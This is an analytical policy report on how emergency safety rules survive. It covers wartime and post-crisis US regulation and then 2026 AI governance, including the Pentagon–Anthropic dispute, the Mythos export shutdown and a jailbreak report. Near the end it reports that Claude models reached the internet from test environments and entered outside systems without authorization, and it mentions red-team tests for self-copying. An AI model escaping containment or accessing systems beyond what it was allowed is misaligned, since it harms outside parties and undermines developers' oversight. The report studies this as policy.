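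Congress let states raise the national speed limit to 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987 and repealed it from December 8, 1995. Farmer (2019) estimated in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* that higher limits caused 36,760 additional deaths between 1993 and 2017, nearly 4 percent of the total. He compared states by their highest posted limit and adjusted for unemployment, young drivers and seat belt use, but not for road improvements. His employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is funded by car insurers, who pay for crashes. Other researchers argued in 1994 that higher interstate limits reduced deaths overall by letting police move to more dangerous roads, but most of the studies Farmer reviews suggest that higher limits increase deaths.

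The speed limit was introduced to save fuel and turned out to improve safety, so it is weak evidence that a crisis revives a stalled reform. It is better evidence of how emergency rules survive. It outlasted its original purpose by two decades because it had gained a second one, safety. It eventually failed because nearly every driver felt the burden and almost no one could know that it had saved them.

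### Dangerous pathogens

Rules on dangerous germs have lasted longer. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, legally obtained plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, prosecutors' difficulties with the case led Congress to restrict such transfers in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which it passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. Laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending one another germs and toxins listed as "select agents". The rule covered only shipments, so a laboratory that already had plague bacteria did not have to report it.

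Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act in June 2002. It extended registration to anyone who possessed or used a listed agent, and the FBI began checking the background of everyone with access. The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review* reports that a few years later, about 12,000 people at some 400 facilities had clearance to study 82 agents, and anyone who broke the rules risked fines or prosecution.

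Critics complain that this system polices people more than it prevents accidents, and the way the rules developed gives them some support. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* treats the select agent program under biosecurity and discusses biosafety separately, as a matter of laboratory best practices. Advice on accidents comes mainly from a manual that the government has published since 1984. The National Academies explain that it sorts laboratory work into four safety levels. No federal law requires every laboratory to follow this guidance.

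The response to the letters may even have put more people at risk from an accident, because the number of laboratories working with select agents rose sharply after 2001. The Scientist mentions infections in 2006, and in 2014 the CDC, which helps run the program, warned about 75 of its own staff that they might have handled live anthrax because a laboratory had not killed the bacteria properly. The Bulletin's writer thought not doing the research was more dangerous, since it leads to vaccines and medicines.

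The criticism goes too far for laboratories on the register, which must write a biosafety plan and report accidental releases as well as thefts. The Federal Select Agent Program (2023) says it has improved both safety and security, though it is judging its own work. The criticism applies better to laboratories that work only with unlisted germs, because the crisis over terrorism produced no general law to prevent accidents there.

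The background checks have a weakness even as a security measure. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists doubt that conclusion. If the FBI is right, the culprit already had authorized access and kept it for years after the new law.

The program has nevertheless survived. Congress has continued to maintain the statute, amending it in 2019 and 2022, according to the legal database CounselStack. The law has no general expiry date, and two permanent agencies run the program. Many of the few hundred organizations that bear its costs rely on government research money.

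### Chemical plants

Security officials also worried after September 11 that terrorists might attack a chemical plant and release a cloud of toxic gas over a city. A plant could reduce that danger by guarding its tanks with fences, cameras and staff checks, or by storing less of the gas. The sewage works in Washington, D.C., for example, replaced its chlorine gas with a form of bleach within weeks of the attacks. This removed the risk of a chlorine leak, whether from a bomb or a faulty valve, so it was both a security measure and a safety practice.

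Engineers had recommended "inherently safer" processes since the 1970s. In 2001 Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill that would have pushed high-risk chemical plants toward them, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in 2002. Chemical companies and their allies lobbied against it. They argued that a government official could not judge the best process for a particular plant, and that a substitute might move the risk elsewhere, for instance by putting more trucks on the road. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate.

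When Congress did act in 2006, it authorized a program that dealt only with security. According to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*, the Department of Homeland Security was to identify high-risk plants and make sure they had security measures. The department issued its rules in 2007. Congress had forbidden it to reject a plant's security plan because a particular measure was missing, so it could not require a safer process. In 2009 the House voted 230 to 193 for a bill that would have let regulators require safer methods at some of the riskiest plants, but the Senate did not take it up.

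Of the four emergencies, this one comes closest to the optimistic account of what a crisis can do, because specialists had a remedy ready and the crisis gave them an obvious new argument for it. The remedy still failed, because fences eased the public's fear and cost the companies less. Once the law required fences, people who wanted safer chemistry could no longer make much use of that fear.

Even the fences did not have permanent legal backing, because Congress had authorized the program only for limited periods and had to keep renewing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 for two more years, but an attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate failed on July 26, shortly before its recess. The authority expired that week. A government notice, reproduced in Chemical Facility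 Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023), told about 3,300 high-risk facilities that the rules no longer bound them. CISA could no longer inspect plants or make them carry out their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet*.

The regulated industry had not asked for the lapse. The chemical distributors' trade association complained that it left companies to face security threats "on their own". Many companies had already spent money on compliance and may not have wanted rivals to escape the expense.

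### The pandemic workplace rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue an emergency temporary standard at once, without the usual months or years of consultation. The power applies if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful agent or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA is supposed to replace the temporary standard with a permanent one within six months.

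OSHA issued an emergency rule on COVID-19 on November 5, 2021. It required employers with at least 100 workers to make sure that each worker was vaccinated or took a weekly test and wore a mask. The rule covered about 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. An appeals court suspended it within days, and another reinstated it in December. The Supreme Court blocked it 6–3 on January 13, 2022. OSHA withdrew it on January 26 (Safety+Health, *Supreme Court halts OSHA's ETS on COVID-19*), 82 days after publishing it.

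The majority in the Supreme Court's *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) reasoned that Congress had empowered OSHA to deal with dangers at work. Because people also caught COVID-19 at home, at school and at ball games, the majority saw a rule for most large employers as general public health policy, which needed clearer permission from Congress. The majority accepted that OSHA could protect people whose jobs carried a special risk, such as researchers working with the virus. In their dissent, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022) answered that the statute plainly covered a new and deadly infectious agent, and that employers could choose masks and tests over vaccination. The two sides disagreed about whether a danger still counts as occupational when it is also present everywhere else. OSHA can require fire exits, for example, even though fires also break out at home.

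The Court also noted that OSHA had used its emergency power only nine times before the pandemic. Opponents sued over six of those rules, and the courts upheld only one in full. An emergency standard can lead to a permanent one. OSHA's first emergency standard limited asbestos dust in December 1971, and a permanent limit followed six months later. But the speed that makes the power attractive also leaves the agency with a thin record to defend in court.

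On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let a different vaccination rule stand. It applied to health facilities that took money from Medicare and Medicaid, the government's two big health insurance programs. As with the child labor clause in 1918, a condition attached to federal money survived when a direct command did not. Like the clause, the rule did not last, and the government withdrew it in 2023 after the public health emergency ended.

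### Comparing the cases

The table puts these four emergencies beside the wartime cases, with the Bureau of Mines as an example of a reform that followed a disaster. It runs from the rules and agencies that lasted longest to those that disappeared.

| Case | Instrument | Enforcement | Fate after the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Mines (US, 1910) | Statute | No right to enter mines until 1941 | Lasted until 1996 |
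| Factory welfare orders (UK, 1916) | Statute | Factory inspectors | Still in use in the 1920s |
| Women's Bureau (US, 1918) | War agency, then statute | No power to order changes | Permanent from 1920 |
| Penicillin tests (US, 1943) | Military purchasing, then statute | Strong | Lasted until 1982 |
| Pathogen rules (US, 1996 and 2002) | Statute | Registration, background checks, penalties | Still amended in 2022 |
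| Radon limit in uranium mines (US, 1967) | Order under an existing statute | No federal limit for the first 17 years of health studies | Tightened in 1971 |
| Radium limit (US, 1941) | Advisory handbook | Unclear | Basis for later limits |
| Tougher ship steel (US, 1940s) | Private construction rules | The body that set the rules | Impact tests added in the 1950s |
| Coal mine code (US, 1946) | Seizure of the mines | Weak until Centralia | Entered the union contract; narrower statute in 1952 |
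| Munitions hours (UK, 1916) | Emergency order | Disputed | Unions and employers agreed on 48 hours |
| TNT rules (UK, 1915–18) | Ministry rules | Uneven | Need shrank with shell filling |
| Army helmets (UK, 1941) | Military order | Strong | Civilians waited until 1973 |
| Ammunition handling (US, 1944) | Navy orders | Navy training and qualification | Bound only the Navy |
| Control charts (US, 1941–45) | Army purchasing | Rejection of bad lots | Many firms dropped them |
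| Shipyard asbestos rules (US, 1943) | Contract condition | Very weak | Dust limit for some contractors in 1952 |
| Ordnance labor standards (US, 1917) | Suggestions to contractors | Persuasion | Ended with war contracts |
| Child labor clause (US, 1918) | Contract condition | Few inspections | A tax replaced it in 1919 |
| Working Conditions Service (US, 1918) | Advisory agency | None | Expired |
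| 55 mph limit (US, 1974) | Statute | Weak | Repealed in 1995 |
| Chemical plant security (US, 2007) | Temporary statute | Inspections | Lapsed in 2023 |
| Pandemic workplace rule (US, 2021) | Emergency agency rule | Blocked by the courts | Withdrawn in 2022 |

Most of the rules that lasted were based on an ordinary statute and maintained by a permanent agency with its own budget. The exceptions also had a permanent organization behind them. A government laboratory kept revising the radium figure, a private standards body wrote the rules for ship steel, and the miners' union kept the coal code in its contract. Rules that depended only on a purchasing department or an emergency power generally lasted only as long as the purchases or the emergency.

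Organized supporters also made a difference, especially the miners' union, along with the women's groups behind the Women's Bureau and the drug companies that backed penicillin testing. Motorists were also organized, but many wanted to drive faster.

A statute alone was not enough, as the speed limit and the chemical program show. The chemical program had nearly everything else on the list, including a budget, an agency and the support of the companies it regulated, but its law had an expiry date. Opponents can end a temporary law by preventing a vote to renew it, without having to win a vote to repeal it.

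Permanent laws may make rules last, or rules with powerful supporters may be more likely to get permanent laws. Both probably happen, and 21 hand-picked cases can't separate the two effects. Penicillin is the best evidence that the law itself matters, because the companies expected certification to be temporary and the program still ran for decades.

A rule can do a great deal of good before Congress repeals it. If the 55 mph speed limit prevented 2,000 deaths a year, the committee's lowest estimate, it saved about 26,000 lives before Congress first relaxed it.

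## How have American defense powers been used on AI companies?

In an executive order on October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to create the first American rule requiring AI developers to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office less than 15 months later. In February 2026, Trump's defense secretary raised the possibility of using the same act to make an AI company drop its limits on military use of its product.

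### A defense law for test results

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, is best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of a factory's other orders and pay companies to expand production of scarce goods. A lesser-known section lets the government demand information from companies that national defense may depend on, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey military suppliers.

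Biden's order applied this section to frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause, would need almost four months to do that:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might help someone design a dangerous germ.

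Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, from theft. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers. The rule therefore covered safety practices, such as checking whether a model might copy itself unprompted, as well as security measures, such as guarding the weights.

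Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before companies released them (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). But companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests, and officials could not stop a release, just as federal coal mine inspectors in 1941 could not order anyone to fix the dangers they found. The public learned little because the Defense Production Act restricts the release of confidential business information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

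The government most likely used a defense law because Congress had passed no law on testing AI models. The act already let the government demand information, even from developers that sold it nothing and so could not be reached through contract conditions. Officials also argued that the military would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and well guarded. Opponents answered that the country faced no emergency and that Congress had meant the act to speed up production, not to regulate software.

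Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No statute specifically required the reporting, so revoking the order was enough to end it.

### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it created a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI. Most of the technical work continued, including tests of whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and research on whether people might lose control of AI systems. That summer the institute launched a fund for research on alignment, the effort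 to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, which had published the radium limit. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it the new jobs of assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what he considered burdensome regulation abroad. It soon published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found easier to hijack than American ones.

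The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The work changed less than its name, because tests of whether models can help with weapons fit either label and had been central from the start. The work lost was mainly on harms that involve no adversary, such as biased decisions. In Britain, research on loss of control of AI continued under the new name, although it is a safety practice by any ordinary definition.

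### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, or a program trained on vast amounts of text to write and carry out tasks. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

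These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts of the conflict that followed. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be included in every AI contract. Defense One (2026) describes the strategy containing this order as treating "responsible AI" as one of the "blockers" to faster progress.

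Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

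The department argued that the military answers to elected leaders and the law, and that a private company should not add its own limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

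Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was a safety practice because it was meant to prevent unintended deaths. Its limit on surveillance restricted what the customer might do on purpose, so it was mostly not a safety practice.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the label implied that Claude was a danger and the act implied that it was essential to national security.

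It is unclear whether the act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. It lets the government put its order ahead of other customers' orders, but under the Commerce Department's rules a company may refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without limits. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model with two sentences removed from the contract. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide.

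Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the military, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). On March 3 Hegseth formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

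### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws for the label, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military purchasing law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
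| Early ruling | Paused the government's measures in March | Refused to suspend the label on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, 2–1, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not reach, change or shut off a model once the military had installed it. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new version before approving it. Lin noted that federal agencies kept working with Anthropic after the label, and that the National Security Agency reportedly began using its new model, Mythos, in April.

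The appeals court in Washington had to apply a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the company's motive did not matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape each one in training, so the department could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse tasks the department considered lawful. Katsas also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

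A weakness of this reasoning is that every AI developer shapes its next model in training. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect, which leaves Anthropic's refusal as the main difference. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a company that openly enforced its own terms.

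The department's supporters think Anthropic's refusal justified the department's actions. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. That argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had accepted from the start that the department could do. It less clearly justifies Hegseth's attempt to bar contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

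The Washington court also considered the war when it refused to suspend the label in April. It weighed one company's financial losses against judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the court's full bench to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the label under the 2018 law remains in force, although Lin struck down the other label.

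In 1918 the War Department used its buying power to put child labor limits into contracts with reluctant factories, whereas in 2026 the department used it to remove contract limits that an AI company wanted.

### Faster adoption and tighter control

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which sets policy for AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Three days earlier he had signed Executive Order 14409, which covers the cybersecurity of advanced models, and a week later an export license order led Anthropic to take two models offline. NSPM-11 replaced a 2024 Biden memorandum whose title included "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence" (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious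 governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to AI and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. They had 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in new models from several companies. The Secretary of War had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word. A reliable system performs as required without failure under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing outside its intended conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. These are ordinary engineering safety requirements, and generals have good reason to want them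 because they need to predict what a weapon will do. Agencies must also prioritize research on these qualities, and defense and intelligence officials must write standard methods for testing them.

Another clause responds to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible security measure against a hostile supplier, but it could also slow repairs. If a developer found that its model misidentified a type of vehicle, it would need official approval before changing the model and could not switch the system off in the meantime.

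Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the government to turn the policy into contract requirements. A company could then lose its contracts for failing to meet reliability requirements, but also for insisting on safety limits of its own, and the military would judge both. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone outside the government could enforce in court, and officials may classify some of the test methods. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as "lip service".

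### Does an arms race lower the bar?

The memorandum justifies speed partly by pointing to competitors who use military AI with little regard for human oversight. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had already argued against this kind of reasoning. Their *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China leads people to accept military AI systems that would fail established safety standards.

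Khlaaf and Myers West mainly compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop methods for deciding how much risk from a technology the public should bear. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year for every million people exposed, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risk and society should decide what to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies now do both. They also accuse the companies of borrowing terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, while dropping the strict tests behind them. They think this would weaken the country, because adversaries could exploit unreliable systems.

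They reject the common defense that an AI system need only make fewer mistakes than a person. Suppose human analysts misidentify one target in 100 and a model misidentifies one in 200. The model still may not be safer, because 100 copies of it might all misread the same unfamiliar object within an hour, while 100 analysts make different mistakes on different days.

The Cold War record is worse than their comparison implies. The US government set no federal radon limit for uranium miners until 1967, and Starr's best-known paper on acceptable risk appeared only in 1969. Nuclear engineers may have set a good standard, but the arms race did not make officials apply it to everyone. This supports their concern about arms races but weakens their claim that the problem was handled well during the Cold War.

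Khlaaf and Myers West's principle also favors neither side in the Anthropic dispute. If engineers should not decide how much risk a society accepts, Hegseth was right to object to a company setting the limits. But Congress had not debated the limits either, and an ultimatum with a three-day deadline is not the public deliberation they want.

The Pentagon replies that delay is dangerous too. It concluded in its January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*. An army without good AI might identify threats too late or hit the wrong building with older methods, and the resulting deaths count as much as deaths from a faulty model. Delay may also be a greater disadvantage with AI than with machine guards. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a two-month test uses up a third of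 that lead.

This reply is strongest for tasks where mistakes do little harm and someone can correct them, such as summarizing reports or searching maintenance records. Officials could let staff use a new model for that work immediately while they continue testing it for targeting. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons concerned cases where a mistake kills someone before anyone can correct it.

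## Did the AI security scares of 2026 bring in safety requirements?

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's limits on Claude, other American officials were starting to worry about what hackers might do with the company's newest model. By December 2026, that fear and a run of accidents in AI companies' own tests had led to an executive order, an 18-day shutdown of two models, several stalled bills and a pledge signed at the White House. Only the shutdown had a legal penalty behind it, and it set no safety standard.

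| Date (2026) | Step | What it required, and of whom | Penalty | Accidents or attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Agencies had to design a review; developers could choose to submit models | None for developers | Attackers |
| June 12 | Export license order | Anthropic needed a license to give any foreign person two models | Fines or prison | Attackers |
| August | Testing framework | Unpublished | None announced | Mainly attackers |
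| September | Bills from Senators Kennedy and Warner | Kennedy's would have made developers install a "kill switch" | Never took effect | A kill switch could help with both |
| September 29 | White House Accord | Six companies promised controls, audits and board oversight | None | Both |
| December 3 | Deadlines for the Accord | The same six promised to hire auditors and set standards | None | Mainly accidents |

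### From Mythos to an executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that large companies among the partners warned the government that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Partners such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks also used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could find them.

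The administration had taken office opposed to regulating AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* traces that position from Trump's first AI order in January 2025 to an action plan that July, which treated AI mainly as a race with China. Mythos made the administration less sure of this position. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with the FDA. Even David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who dismissed most warnings about AI, conceded that these risks were "more on the real side".

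People close to Silicon Valley objected, and the White House canceled a signing planned for May 21. Trump signed a milder text, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, without a public ceremony. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a reversal, because 17 months earlier Trump had revoked Biden's rule on reporting safety tests.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, gives the important decisions to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and conducts hacking operations. Its director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which AI systems are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those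 partners. The order also gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

Because the order defines covered models by their hacking ability, a model with little or no such ability would escape review even if it could help design a deadly virus or ignored its developer's instructions. Biden's mandatory rule had covered more than hacking. The new review is stronger in one respect, since officials can test models themselves instead of relying on company reports. But the government already had that kind of access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI under their 2024 agreements. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish test results. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for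 money to run the clearinghouse.

Under section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. This reassured companies that feared Hassett's idea, but it left the government free to use other laws, which it did ten days later.

### Eighteen days offline

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic now needed a license to provide its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models to any foreign person anywhere. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24-hour scramble that preceded the order. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get past the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company concluded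 that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30.

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which punishes willful violations with up to 20 years in prison. Its rules treat some disclosures of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exports, but it is unsettled whether they cover someone who only types questions into a model. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

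The best argument for the order is that the danger of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. The same trick might get a weak model to write a clumsy virus and get Mythos to find a flaw in a power company's network. If attackers could already use Mythos this way, waiting weeks for a review would have been reckless. Anthropic answered that many openly available models had the same vulnerability and that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. If the company was right, the order removed two models while attackers could still use others, though perhaps less capable ones. The technical findings remain unpublished, and it is unclear whether any third party checked them.

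Rasser, who doesn't take Anthropic's side on the technical question, thinks the real failure was that the government had no trusted process for checking such a claim and no response milder than a ban. He would have Congress create an agency to review models. Interior Secretary Krug closed mines just as abruptly after Centralia, but the mines had a published code to meet and Anthropic did not.

### Choosing who gets access

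The government also restricted OpenAI that month, though accounts differ on how. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that it barred the company from publicly releasing its latest model. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, officials asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

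In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Safety was not the only consideration. When the White House reportedly withheld Mythos from more firms, officials cited a shortage of computing power as an important reason.

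Companies that had welcomed Trump's hands-off approach found the new system hard to plan around. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. That regulation had required more of them on paper, but a company could tell from the threshold whether it applied.

The June order was supposed to settle such questions within 60 days. Shortly before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed as unknown the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether participation was really voluntary. The White House finalized its framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in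 mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) raised the questions of which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which test American models.

The framework's review does not cover open-weight models, according to クラウド Watch's Japanese technology column *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). This weakens the framework even against attackers, who can download such a model's weights and remove its safeguards. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have copied. The review therefore misses the releases that are hardest to undo, though officials may have had practical reasons for the exemption, since open-weight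 developers include universities and foreign companies.

The secrecy has some justification, because publishing the hacking tests would let a developer train a model to pass them and might give attackers ideas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified test but objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and judges which models reach it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that a hospital or water company can find out what it must do to get early access.

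### Accidents in the laboratory

The order, the shutdown and the framework all grew out of the fear that someone would misuse a model. Over the summer, companies disclosed a different problem, in which models got into other people's computer systems without anyone intending it. One incident involved OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorization. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

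A review before release comes too late to prevent an accident of this kind, which happens while the model is still in testing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins had warned in July that some of the most serious future risks might come from companies' internal use of their models. The review could still help indirectly. A model that is good at hacking can do more damage if it escapes from a test, so a developer warned about its abilities would know to isolate it more carefully, but the warning would have to come before the developer's own tests began.

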